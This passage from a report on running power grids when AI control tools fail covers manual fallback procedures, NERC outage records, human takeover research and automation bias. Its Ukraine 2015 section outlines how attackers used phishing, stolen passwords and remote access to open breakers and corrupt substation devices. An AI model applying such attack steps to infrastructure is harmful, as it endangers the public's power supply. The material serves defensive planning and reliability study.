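That reaches the limit exactly, so the operator might move 100 megawatts to leave a small margin. Both plants have to change output together, or the area will be short of power in the meantime. Engineers can calculate these factors in advance and print them, but a list for the normal grid may be badly wrong after a line goes out. The operator should test the change in a power-flow program, or ask the reliability coordinator to do so, before giving the order.

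Operators still relieve congestion manually as part of their ordinary work. ERCOT (2025) issued a public notice at 01:58 on 1 April that it was taking manual action for an "unsolved contingency" in its West region, and cancelled the notice at 05:15.

Voltage problems need local fixes, because reactive power, which supports voltage, doesn't travel well over long lines. Automatic regulators at power plants keep controlling the voltage nearby without input from the control room. The system operator can also switch on capacitor banks to raise voltage or reactors to lower it, adjust transformers, and ask plants to change their target voltage. Plants respond much faster than capacitors, so it is usually better to switch on capacitors first and keep the plants' reactive power in reserve for sudden events.

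If an operator waits while the voltage is falling, capacitors become less effective because their output falls with the square of the voltage. A bank that supplies 100 megavars at normal voltage supplies only 81 at 90% of normal. After switching one bank, the operator should let the voltage settle before switching the next, because several small corrections may add up to an overvoltage.

If remote commands or measurements have also failed, field staff have to go to substations. There they can read meters, confirm whether a breaker is open and operate equipment on the system operator's order. The company should send them before the need is certain, because a crew 90 minutes away can't help with a problem that has to be solved in 20. A company with 12 crews and 60 substations can staff only one in five. It makes sense to start with substations at the ends of tie-lines, those that connect large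 power plants, those with capacitor banks and those where staff would have to disconnect customers by hand.

Losing one AI tool would seldom justify this effort while SCADA still works. The effort becomes necessary when the same fault also prevents control room operators from monitoring the grid or sending remote commands.

### Disconnecting customers

Disconnecting customers is the last resort, but operators who wait too long may have to disconnect far more of them. ERCOT's procedure for low frequency, for example, times its steps from the moment the frequency-based limit for ACE is broken, at 59.91 hertz. With ERCOT's frequency bias, that corresponds to a shortage of about 806 megawatts.

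| Minutes below the limit | Main actions in ERCOT's procedure |
|---|---|
| 10 | Call companies whose plants are below their set-points; raise the dispatch target by hand; call on slower reserve if nothing else is left |
| 15 | Cut exports over direct-current links; have large customers under contract reduce their use |
| 20 | Consider releasing the fastest reserve; the highest emergency level becomes available |
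| 25 | Declare the highest emergency level and disconnect other customers |

If the steady frequency falls below 59.5 hertz, ERCOT must declare the highest emergency level at once. In an emergency caused by low reserves, its operators must call on all customers under contract before they disconnect anyone else.

PJM can also order large customers with their own generators to be ready to move to backup generation within 15 minutes, according to the American Public Power Association. PJM would give this order only after using all available power plants and load management, and before reducing voltage or disconnecting customers.

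Operators also need to decide in advance how much demand each company will disconnect. PJM's emergency manual (2026) includes tables that allocate the cuts. If a region had to cut 400 megawatts and three companies' shares were 50%, 30% and 20%, they would disconnect 200, 120 and 80 megawatts. Each company should avoid disconnecting hospitals and similar customers where it can. It should also leave enough demand connected on the circuits that relays disconnect automatically at low frequency, because those relays may still have to act.

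### What people cannot do by hand

People can't react fast enough to replace a controller that acts in less than a second, so those tasks need the fast local controls described earlier. People are also too slow to control many devices individually. PJM's AGC runs every two seconds, or 150 times in five minutes. If a telephone order takes one minute, including repetition, one system operator can instruct only five plants in those five minutes. One round of calls for 2,000 batteries would take more than 33 hours. The operator can only give a few companies a total for their whole fleets, which works only if those companies' own control software is still running.

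People also can't find the cheapest safe combination of energy and reserves by hand. PJM's dispatch program runs every five minutes and considers the two together while respecting line limits. A person can find a combination that works, but it will probably cost more and need wider margins, because nobody can test it by hand against every outage.

AEMO treats normal operation of the market in a region as impossible if a power system emergency forces it to give manual instructions that affect at least 20% of the region's predicted demand. This threshold is a market criterion, not a physical limit, and AEMO can keep the grid running while the market is suspended. But it suggests that a company should not plan to run a large, complicated grid by telephone for days.

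### Returning the tool to service

ERCOT ends its fallback for the dispatch program once the program produces valid solutions again. The system operator removes the emergency set-points and cancels the notices with everyone who received them. After an AGC failure, the operator also tells the company that was holding the frequency to stop, and cancels any extra orders to plants. A manual correction to the dispatch target stays in force until someone removes it, so ERCOT's frequency procedure includes a reminder to remove it.

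After a spike in the measurements, ERCOT's operators verify that good values have replaced the bad ones, because the forecasting tool would otherwise use the bad ones again later. Checking the data matters even more for an AI tool that regularly retrains on recent data, because it could learn from a few hours of false measurements or of unusual operation during the fallback.

AEMO sets a stricter condition for restarting its market. Its staff must first remove the cause of the suspension, or do enough to keep it from affecting the market. They must also judge that there is minimal chance of the same cause leading to another suspension within 24 hours. After a failure of its own systems, AEMO gives at least 30 minutes' notice before the market resumes.

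An AI tool can produce valid output without having recovered, so the remaining steps extend the procedure to AI. Engineers should first reproduce the failure with the saved inputs, then repair the tool and show that it handles those inputs correctly. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise companies to test AI systems sufficiently outside the production environment before testing them in it. If the tool failed because a condition was missing from its training data, and the company can't retrain it yet, the company could block the tool whenever that condition occurs.

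The tool should then run on live data without authority to act, while the system operators continue to do the work. Software should record and compare the results, because a comparison that depends on busy people reading the screen may never happen. Swissgrid's operators hardly used its balancing tool when it only gave advice.

Engineers can compare the tool's forecasts with what happened. Nobody carries out the tool's commands during the trial, so engineers can run both its choice and the operator's through a grid model and compare line loadings, reserves and cost. Someone should be able to explain every large difference, though a difference doesn't prove that the tool is wrong.

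The trial has to be long enough to reveal rare errors. If a tool makes n independent decisions without a serious error, the true error rate is, with 95% confidence, below roughly 3/n. A tool that decides every 15 minutes makes 96 decisions a day. Showing that fewer than 1% are seriously wrong takes 300 decisions without a serious error, or just over three days. Showing that fewer than 0.1% are takes 3,000, or about a month. Successive decisions resemble one another, so the evidence is weaker than these figures imply. The trial should also include the conditions in which the tool failed. Engineers would learn little from a month of mild weather about a tool that failed in a heatwave, so they should add recorded hot days.

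Authority can then return to the tool in stages. At first the tool might only make recommendations, and later carry out those that a system operator approves. After that it could act alone within a small limit, for instance 50 megawatts, during quiet hours with a full shift present. Each stage needs a minimum duration and a written threshold for going back. The system operators on shift should be able to refuse the next stage, because they will have to take over if the tool fails.

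Before the tool is given any authority, somebody must clear everything left over from the fallback, including hand-entered values, manual corrections and telephone orders still in force. The tool should start from the plants' current output, and the system operator should announce the exact time of the transfer. From that moment, the person who has been balancing by hand must stop giving orders, or that person and the tool will both correct the same shortage.

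## What happened when control rooms knew their tools were gone

A control room can begin an orderly handover only once it knows that a tool has failed. In Ohio in 2003, operators took almost an hour and a half to find out. North American companies have since reported hundreds of other software outages, most of which ended within an hour or two without affecting customers. In Ukraine in 2015, attackers took over three companies' control systems while staff watched, and crews had to restore power by hand. All these cases involved conventional software, so they apply to AI control tools only by analogy.

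### NERC's record of EMS outages

NERC collects reports of failures in energy management systems (EMS) through a largely voluntary programme. A failure counts if a control room loses monitoring or control for at least 30 continuous minutes and this significantly affects its ability to make operating decisions. Companies reported 521 such events between October 2013 and April 2019, a little over 90 a year. NERC also analysed the 220 events from 2018 to 2020, which include some of the 521.

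| Function lost, 2018–2020 | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| State estimator or contingency analysis | 103 | 47% |
| SCADA | 77 | 35% |
| Substation terminals that send measurements | 25 | 11% |
| Data links to other control rooms | 13 | 6% |
| Automatic generation control (AGC) | 2 | 1% |

Losing SCADA is the more serious failure, because system operators who lose only the state estimator still have measurements and remote control.

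The median tool outage lasted 60 minutes in 2018 and 2019 and 62.5 minutes in 2020. None of the 220 events led to the loss of a power plant, a transmission line or any customer's supply. Breakers stay closed when a control-room computer fails, so power keeps flowing until something else changes. In *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, published by the security training organisation SANS, an investigator recalls seeing many SCADA systems fail without any effect on the power supply.

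When NERC published its analysis, it had reviewed 203 of the events and found a root cause for 135. Almost half of those causes were in management and organisation, and about a quarter were in design or engineering. In one case, a network team doing maintenance from home accidentally cut off the control room's SCADA data. The team didn't notice because its own remote connection had dropped too, and nobody from the control room was on the conference call.

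The most common contributing causes NERC recorded were an inadequate communications path (69 times) and software failure (56). Both losses of AGC came from bugs in routine software updates, and similar bugs could just as easily disable an AI tool.

Bad data contributed 39 times. In one example from NERC, a state estimator failed because a neighbouring company's data showed a generator producing 3,000 megavars of reactive power, far more than that type of unit could produce. A learned model given the same reading might have returned a plausible answer instead of failing visibly.

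Staff did not notice every outage immediately. In 36 cases, one contributing cause NERC listed was an error that people could not detect, mostly because it had no alarm. In some of these outages, operators may have been making decisions from old data before they noticed the failure.

To address these causes, NERC advises companies to keep their grid models up to date and to test backup generators and batteries every month, since 16 outages at transmission companies began with a loss of power. It advises companies that buy data links from two vendors to check that the links don't meet at a common hub. It also recommends having in-house staff who can repair the software. Many companies now keep a support team on site around the clock, and NERC credits these teams with making outages much shorter.

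NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) counts 42 EMS events in 2024, up from 33 in 2023. No customer lost supply in any of the 2024 events, although 27 of them were complete losses of monitoring or control. Some companies ran their EMS in one control centre while their operators worked in another, and lost the whole system when the link between the two failed. One cause of these link failures was an expired licence for the encrypted connection. Another company lost monitoring and control after it replaced a failed satellite clock and configured the network time incorrectly.

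From 2020 to 2024, the average EMS outage lasted 77 minutes, and software was the leading cause. NERC calculates that the EMS was available 99.992% of the time over those years, or about 42 minutes of outage per year.

### Missing reports and calm days

The number of reported events fell from 88 in 2018 to 58 in 2020, probably partly because the reporting rules changed. In April 2019, the new version of the event-reporting standard took effect in the United States and several Canadian provinces. It covers only complete losses of monitoring or control. Reports of losing the state estimator or contingency analysis, which is a partial loss, fell 60% between 2018 and 2020, while reports of losing SCADA rose from 23 to 30.

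Reliability coordinators provide a rough comparison, because the new version was not in force in some Canadian provinces. Canadian coordinators reported 4 events in 2018 and 9 in 2020, while U.S. coordinators reported 8 and 2. These numbers are small, and NERC thinks better support also reduced the number of outages that reached 30 minutes. Still, the opposite trends suggest that many partial failures in the United States were no longer reported.

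About one in ten transmission companies reported an event in any given year. The others may have had no outages, had only short ones, or not reported the outages they had.

The record of no lost customers is also weak evidence that tool outages are safe when the grid is stressed. If the 262 events of 2018–2020 and 2024 were independent, the absence of losses would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.1% of tool outages interrupt supply. But that figure is an average over mostly calm days. If the grid is seriously stressed 2% of the time, only about five of the 262 outages would have fallen in stressed hours. Even if 45% of tool outages under stress interrupted supply, five of them would have a 5% chance of causing no losses.

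The real number of outages under stress could be even lower than five, because companies usually avoid maintenance and software changes on difficult days. The record therefore suggests that a control room can usually get through an hour without its software, but it provides almost no evidence about an hour in which lines are also failing.

### The attack on three Ukrainian companies

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies in Ukraine, which deliver electricity from the transmission grid to homes and businesses. The attackers had got into the companies' office networks months earlier through emails with infected attachments. They stole passwords and logged in through the companies' own remote-access connections, which required only a user name and password.

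At about 15:30, breakers began to open at the first two companies, and the third followed about half an hour later. At some control desks, operators watched the cursor move across the screen and open breakers but could not stop it. *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2016) reports that more than 130 megawatts of demand was lost and over 50 substations were affected.

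At 16:10, staff at one company disabled the administrator account that the attackers were using. The attackers switched to a second account and carried on. Staff then shut down the whole SCADA system, and later the remote-access connection. Another company cut off remote access in time to save only one substation.

Shutting down SCADA stopped the false commands but left the operators without measurements or remote control. The separate identity and blocking switch described earlier would let operators stop an AI control tool and keep SCADA, as long as the attackers or the fault couldn't reach other accounts.

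The attackers had also made it harder to restore power. They corrupted the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, so the operators couldn't have closed the breakers remotely even with working computers. They erased hard disks and scheduled the backup power for some servers and a telephone exchange to switch off.

They also flooded call centres with thousands of bogus calls. Whitehead and colleagues report that Kyivoblenergo, the company serving the area around the capital, said the calls slowed its response because customers couldn't tell it where the power was out. In *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), SANS and E-ISAC, the North American power industry's centre for sharing security information, consider it more likely that the attackers meant to frustrate customers. Either way, Kyivoblenergo lost a source of information that didn't depend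 on SCADA.

The companies sent crews to the substations, where they switched the equipment to manual mode and closed the breakers by hand. According to SANS, Kyivoblenergo had reconnected all of its 80,000 affected customers by 18:56, about three and a half hours after the attack began. Restoration took three to six hours across the three companies.

Normal operation took much longer to return. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), a US government alert issued 64 days after the attack, reports that all three companies were still working under constraints. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), staff were still operating the substations manually more than two months after the attack because they couldn't control the breakers remotely.

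The main facts are well supported, although much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. An American team interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations for the alert but could not independently review the technical evidence. SANS and E-ISAC had access to malware samples and some SCADA logs, and rate the attack as confirmed. The accounts disagree on details such as the number of substations. SANS and E-ISAC count at least 27 but suspect this is too low, and Kyivoblenergo alone reported 30.

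In a second attack a year later, a substation belonging to Ukraine's transmission company, Ukrenergo, lost power shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016. Slowik (2018) reports in a conference presentation that the company switched to manual mode and began restoring power within 30 minutes. That was faster than in 2015, but the operators had one substation to deal with instead of dozens.

### Whether a more automated company could do the same

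The attackers had disabled the devices between the control room and the equipment, so even a backup computer could not have closed the breakers. Crews with local switching skill had to reach the right substation, take the equipment out of remote control and close the right breakers without endangering anyone working on the lines.

The crews also had several advantages. The attackers had opened the breakers without destroying them, and the transmission grid that supplied the substations was still working. Power returned as soon as a crew closed the right breakers. The 130 megawatts lost were a small part of Ukraine's demand, and nobody had to restart power plants or balance an isolated grid.

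These companies used remotely controlled breakers, which SANS and E-ISAC think made them attractive targets. But they still had people who could operate the substations without remote control. SANS warns that companies that rely more on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems manually.

The number of crews alone can determine the outcome. Suppose a company has to visit 50 substations and each visit takes 90 minutes, including travel. To finish in six hours, it needs 13 crews, each making up to four visits. Six crews would take 13.5 hours. If only two of those six knew how to switch by hand, the work would take 37.5 hours.

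Working without automation for months requires even more people. Keeping one person at a substation around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. For all 50 substations, the company would need about 210 people, not counting cover for holidays and illness. Periodic visits would require far fewer people, but the control room would learn of problems later.

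SANS and E-ISAC found nothing specific to Ukraine in the attackers' methods, but noted that a similar attack could have different effects elsewhere. A company with many remote-controlled substations and few switching crews should therefore not assume it could restore power in six hours. Losing an AI control tool would not normally require such an effort, because SCADA would still work, but it could if the same fault also disabled SCADA and the company had let its manual switching capacity shrink.

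### Restoring a grid without SCADA or an EMS

FERC (2017) worked with NERC and its regional bodies to study the harder problem of restoring the grid after a widespread blackout when SCADA or the EMS is also unavailable. The attack in Ukraine was one reason for the study. Eight unnamed companies took part voluntarily. The study team reviewed their plans, visited them and discussed several scenarios, from the loss of some substation data to a complete loss of SCADA.

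All eight companies said they could carry out their restoration plans without these systems, but more slowly. They estimated that restoring the whole grid after a widespread blackout could take more than a day even with SCADA. FERC doesn't give a figure for how much longer it would take without SCADA.

The first steps in restoring power depend little on the control room's software. Staff at some power plants can start them without outside power and control the frequency locally. Field crews then connect lines and customers step by step, forming separate energised areas called islands. Trained staff at substations can join two islands without SCADA. Even a working state estimator would be of no use at first, because it analyses a grid that is already energised.

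The delay grows as more of the grid comes back. Each time the operators reconnect customers, they must coordinate by phone with a power plant and one or more substations, then wait for someone to report the voltage. Once islands are connected, contingency analysis becomes important again. Several companies said they might keep islands separate for longer if SCADA was still down, so that another failure would black out a smaller area.

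#### People, telephones and batteries

The companies would need many more people in the field. After a crew finished switching at a substation, some companies would send someone else to read the meters so the crew could move on. These people might be line workers or construction staff who don't normally read meters. Most of the companies planned 12-hour shifts for field staff, or up to 16 hours in an emergency.

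The control room would need extra people too, to turn hundreds of telephoned readings into a usable picture of the grid. Some companies assign people to mark the state of lines and breakers on paper diagrams with coloured pins. Others have a separate person organise incoming data, or use spreadsheets to track the reserve in each island. Units can also cause trouble, because substation meters generally show amperes while control rooms work in megawatts. At 345 kilovolts, for example, 1,000 amperes corresponds to about 598 megavolt-amperes. One company gives its operators conversion tables.

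All this depends on being able to talk. The companies had radio or other wireless systems and satellite phones as backups, but worried that everyone would try to use the same public networks at once. Satellite calls also have a delay that makes conversation harder. Most preferred to own their communications equipment so they wouldn't depend on a vendor during a crisis.

Substations could run out of backup power before the grid was restored, since their batteries typically last at least eight hours and restoration could take more than a day. Some companies had installed generators at the most important substations or kept portable ones. One company pointed out that a contract for emergency fuel isn't enough, because the supplier also needs power to pump fuel into its trucks and open the garage doors.

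#### What FERC recommended

FERC made five recommendations. Companies should make sure their backup communications can handle the extra traffic, and plan for the additional field and control-room staff, including food, shelter and transport. They should equip critical substations with backup power that lasts longer than the usual batteries. They should also prepare analysis tools that work without SCADA, such as a grid model that engineers update with readings received by telephone. They should practise restoration without SCADA or an EMS, which most of the eight companies had not done.

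That last finding limits how far we can rely on the companies' confidence. The study team deliberately chose companies it considered competent, several of which had experience of major storms or blackouts, and it mostly assessed plans instead of watching people carry them out. The results are good evidence of what restoration without SCADA would require, but weaker evidence that an average company could do it.

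### Why AI failures may leave no public record

None of the failures above involved an AI control tool, as far as the published accounts show. NERC sorts events by the EMS function lost and by broad causes such as software, with no category for AI, so its statistics can't show how often AI control tools fail.

Most AI failures would also fall below the reporting threshold, because the control room would still have monitoring and control. If 30 AI tools each failed four times a year and the fallback worked every time, the event-reporting standard would not require a report on any of the 120 failures. Reports of lost state estimators fell sharply after 2019, which suggests that partial failures like these can easily go unreported.

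Wrong output is even harder to trace. If an AI tool forecasts too little demand and the grid runs short of reserve, the public record may show only a reserve shortage on a hot day. The public would learn that AI was involved only if the company investigated the forecast and published its findings. A company can also switch off a disappointing tool or let a pilot project end without announcing it, and neither the company nor its vendor has much reason to publicise the failure.

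AI tools that act on the grid are also new. The Swiss balancing autopilot has only sent its own orders since May 2025. A year and a half is too short to reveal failures that happen once every few years, especially those that need a rare combination of bad data and a stressed grid. A lack of public incidents would be weak evidence that AI control tools are reliable and no evidence that operators can manage without them.

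### What made the difference

The cases differ too much for their outcomes to be compared directly. Waiting an hour for a state estimator on a quiet day is much easier than restoring a blacked-out grid by telephone.

| | Typical EMS outage | Ukraine, 2015 | Blackout without SCADA (planning study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Alarm or stalled program, sometimes late | Breakers opening on the screen | The blackout itself |
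| Time available | Often hours, if nothing else fails | Almost none before customers lost power | A day or more, but about 8 hours of battery power at many substations |
| Independent data | Remaining measurements; other control rooms | Crews at substations; few customer calls | Plant frequency meters; telephoned readings |
| Staff | Operators and software support | Crews able to switch by hand | Many extra field and control-room staff |
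| Grid stress | Probably low in most cases | Local outages; transmission grid working | Extreme |

Knowing about the failure helped only when operators had time to act. The Ukrainian operators saw what was happening almost at once but still lost dozens of substations, because the attackers could open breakers faster than staff could lock them out. In a typical EMS outage, operators have time mainly because the grid doesn't change much. FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio also had some time but didn't know they needed to act.

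Losing an AI tool that only gives advice would be most like losing the state estimator, because operators would keep their measurements and remote control. An AI tool that sent harmful commands would be closer to the Ukrainian case, except that operators could probably still use SCADA to reverse them. The damage would depend on how many devices the tool could control and how quickly someone could block it.

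The staff in these cases also had the advantage of falling back mostly on work that was still part of somebody's job, such as reading meters, switching equipment or running a conventional program. Operators of an AI tool may lack that advantage, and none of the cases shows how well people take over a task they have stopped doing themselves.

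## How well people take over from automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people find it hard to take over a task that a machine normally does. Engineers automate the work they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, including abnormal situations, which are the hardest part of the job. Automation also removes the routine work that kept operators in practice. When the machine hands back control, something is usually wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day.

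Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote about conventional automation in industrial plants and cockpits, but the argument also applies to a system operator who supervises an AI control tool. People who control a process by hand keep a mental picture of it, including what they have just changed and what they expect to happen next. This picture takes time to build, so operators in manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act sooner has very little information to go on.

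Watching the automation doesn't keep an operator's understanding of the grid up to date. Even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed a computer because it weighs more factors faster than a person can, the operator can't check each decision as the computer makes it and can only judge whether it looks acceptable.

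### Laboratory experiments

Most experiments on how well people take over from automation used students and simple simulations, and they predate today's AI control tools, so their results apply to those tools only by analogy.

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) compared ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. Thirty university students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two trials, the automation handed control to the student three times, at random moments, for one minute each time. In the other two, the screen froze three times while the student answered questions about the state of the task. These questions measured situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, understanding it and being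 able to predict what comes next.

While the automation worked, the students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out. They dealt with fewer when both they and the computer proposed strategies. Congestion tools may have the same problem, because they usually add their own options to those the operator already has in mind.

Two years earlier, Endsley had linked awareness to takeover in an experiment where an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists) automated a navigation task. When the system failed, low awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much control people kept while the system worked strongly affected how much awareness they lost.

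A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation, found that more automation led to better results while it worked and worse results after it failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom worked on that analysis, compare this pattern in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020) to trees that fall harder the higher they are.

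The original papers rarely gave effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. Tau is +1 if every step up in automation comes with a higher score, −1 if every step up comes with a lower one, and near 0 if scores don't consistently rise or fall.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
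|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

These figures show how consistently the results moved in one direction, not by how much, so a tau of −0.34 doesn't mean that people performed 34% worse. The results also varied between experiments. For performance after a failure, tau was −0.84 in Endsley's navigation task but +0.03 in Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), where awareness rose with automation.

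Six of the experiments compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also selected an action. Performance after a failure tended to be worse when the automation also selected an action (tau = −0.90), but only two of the six measured it. If the result holds for grids, operators would cope much better with losing a demand forecast than with losing a tool that picks the switching plan or, like the Swiss balancing autopilot, places the orders.

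The meta-analysis found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without risk, and each increase in automation seemed to add some. Many researchers had hoped that a medium degree would bring most of the benefits and still keep people sufficiently involved, an assumption described in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*.

Automation can also hide a problem until it is too big for a person to fix. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine, so the pilot didn't notice the failure. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. On the invented evening described earlier, automatic generation control (AGC) hid the low forecast in the same way.

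### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Nuclear control rooms are a closer comparison, because their trained crews work in shifts, follow written procedures and see the process only through instruments. The best-known experiment with such crews contradicts the laboratory results.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), had already objected that only four of the 18 pooled experiments included anyone other than students. Only one of those four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured manual performance after a failure, and its tau was 0.

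Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported on licensed crews who carried out realistic procedures in a simulator of a whole nuclear plant, with varying degrees of help from a computer system. The crews' situation awareness increased with more automation, but the researchers found no effect on performance in the failure task.

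Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. A valve in the simulated plant failed, but the help system kept working and the crews could use it to deal with the fault. The awareness test covered which measurements were important at a given moment, but not their values. There was no measure of routine performance for comparison, and eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The crews' own ratings did indicate that more automation left them further out of the loop.

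The reply's main point is correct, because data from crews who keep their tool can't show what happens to people who lose it. But that doesn't make the laboratory evidence any more representative of experts. Neither side has data on professionals who lose a tool after relying on it for months, which is the case that matters most for AI control tools.

### Takeover times in cars and control rooms

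Research on automated driving gives takeover times. Schwarz, in a paper on when a car should ask its driver to take over, cites data suggesting that drivers of highly automated cars take about 15 seconds to regain control, and that the car may not be fully steady for 40 seconds. They also react more slowly to a critical event than drivers who were steering all along, perhaps partly because of where they look. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, call earlier findings mixed, but note that some studies recorded a marked increase in glances away from the road.

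A system operator would usually need much longer than a driver to take over from automation. A driver who looks up can see most of what matters through the windscreen, and the car responds to the steering wheel at once. The system operator has to find out which lines are out of service, which orders are still in force and what is happening on neighbouring grids. The grid also responds more slowly than a car, because power plants take minutes to change their output.

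Bainbridge's figure of 15 to 30 minutes is therefore a better guide for grids, although it comes from how operators prepared for a shift, not from measurements of takeover time. It is three to six times the five minutes allowed for the fallback to take over in the earlier time-budget example. Many grid problems leave operators that much time, but some don't. On the grid described at the start, if nothing responded to the loss of a large plant, frequency would reach the level for disconnecting customers in four seconds, too soon even for someone who could take over in an attentive driver's 15 seconds.

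### Trials with grid operators and grid AI

The most detailed trial of a grid AI tool had one participant. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial, which took place at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in a replica of a utility control room with a simulated 118-node grid. The tool, ACAT, used a neural network to recommend actions when contingency analysis showed that an outage would break a limit. ACAT was an early prototype, and the researchers treated the trial as a pilot.

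The participant had one day of training on an unfamiliar grid and then solved seven scenarios, each with and without ACAT. The researchers recorded the time taken and scored the size of the intervention, counting switching operations and changes in plant output. A lower score means less disturbance to the grid.

| Scenario | Seconds without AI | Seconds with AI | Intervention without AI | Intervention with AI |
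|---|---|---|---|---|
| High voltage, north (easy) | 591 | Solved from memory | 2 | 1 |
| High voltage, west (easy) | 462 | 103 | 77 | 296 |
| Lost line between regions (easy) | 417 | 630 | 568 | 491 |
| Lost transformer, south (medium) | 468 | 918 | 369 | 182 |
| Lost line, risk of voltage collapse (medium) | 605 | 721 | 448 | 592 |
| Lost transformer, west (medium) | 289 | 148 | 203 | 370 |
| Contingency analysis fails (hard) | 560 | 746 | 565 | 876 |

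The times without AI are from the first attempt. Leaving out the scenario solved from memory, the participant was slower with AI in four of six cases. In three of those four, the run with AI was the first time the participant had seen the scenario, so unfamiliarity may explain the delay. It can't explain the delay in the fourth, the lost transformer in the south, because the participant had already solved that scenario without AI. With AI, the participant needed 918 seconds, longer than the 15 minutes the control-room manual allowed for correcting seriously low voltage, but the intervention was only half as large.

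The participant said that interpreting ACAT's advice took longer than solving the problem without it. The tool identified substations by number, while operators know them by name. It also too often recommended disconnecting customers, which operators treat as a last resort. The participant solved every scenario without disconnecting any customers. In five scenarios, average ratings of trust in ACAT were between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the written procedures. The participant's trust didn't recover even when the tool led to a better result.

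In the hard scenario tested by Wenskovitch and colleagues, the conventional contingency analysis could not find a solution, so the participant had to manage without it. The participant prevented the blackout both times, first in about 12 minutes with ACAT and the procedures, and later in about 9 minutes with the procedures alone. This is direct but very limited evidence that a prepared person can cope for a few minutes without contingency analysis. The researchers never made the AI fail on purpose.

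In one run, the participant didn't fully carry out a plan they had already tested successfully, so better advice wouldn't have prevented the error. After the loss of the western transformer, they used ACAT and found a solution that removed every violation in the study copy of the grid. On the simulated live grid, they left out one of the steps, confident that the rest would be enough, and some limits were still violated.

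TenneT's congestion tool, GridOptions, has real users. For *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) observed work in TenneT's control room, where operators had to piece together information from many separate systems and often react quickly because conditions differed from the forecast. GridOptions gives advice in one direction only, from the tool to the operator. Koster designed screens for operators to develop a plan with the tool, and asked experts for feedback on them. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) addresses the same problem. *User experience evaluation of an AI-based decision-support tool* adds new measures of how well such a tool suits its users, based on an analysis of the thinking that each interaction requires.

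Research of this kind can make a tool easier to use. To find out whether operators would notice harmful switching plans, researchers would have to include some and count how many the operators approved.

So far, the evidence from grids suggests that people trust AI too little rather than too much. The participant at the laboratory often avoided ACAT, and Swissgrid's operators hardly used their balancing tool while it only gave advice. But these people were new to the tools, and ACAT's advice was sometimes visibly odd. People are more likely to trust a tool too much after months of good advice.

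### How an operator comes to approve bad advice

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In habitual approval, people simply stop looking for contrary evidence. An invented case shows how both can lead to the same mistake.

At 15:00 a field crew calls the control room to report a damaged clamp on line B. Until they repair it, the line may carry 400 megawatts instead of 500. The system operator writes the new limit in the shift log, but nobody enters it in the database that the AI tool uses. At 17:40 the tool recommends closing a switch to relieve line A, which would raise the flow on line B from 350 to 450 megawatts. The screen shows that line B would then be at 90% of its limit, but it would be at 112.5% of the reduced limit.

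An operator shows automation bias if they remember the call but approve the plan anyway, because they trust the tool more than their own note and assume it must have the new limit by now. Another operator might approve the plan without thinking about line B, because the last few hundred recommendations were fine. Running the plan through the conventional power-flow program might not help either of them, since that program may use the same database.

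Suppose the tool makes 20 recommendations per shift, one in 500 is harmful, and a proper check takes 4 minutes. Checking them all would take 80 minutes per shift, and the operator would find one harmful recommendation every 25 shifts on average, after more than 33 hours of checking. Skipping a check on a busy evening seems sensible and almost always turns out well, so it can easily become a habit.

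A company would need a long time to tell from approval records that an operator approves recommendations without checking them. A perfectly careful operator would approve 99.8% of the recommendations, and one who never checked would approve all of them. To find out which kind of operator it has, the company needs to include wrong advice in a simulator exercise.

### Explanations, confidence figures and deciding first

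An explanation helps if it shows the operator something they can recognise as wrong. In the example, "This plan assumes a limit of 500 megawatts on line B" would give the operator a good chance of remembering the telephone call, while "This plan relieves line A by 12%" would be useless. An operator can read one such assumption in a few seconds, but a list of 40 would take minutes, and operators would soon stop reading such lists.

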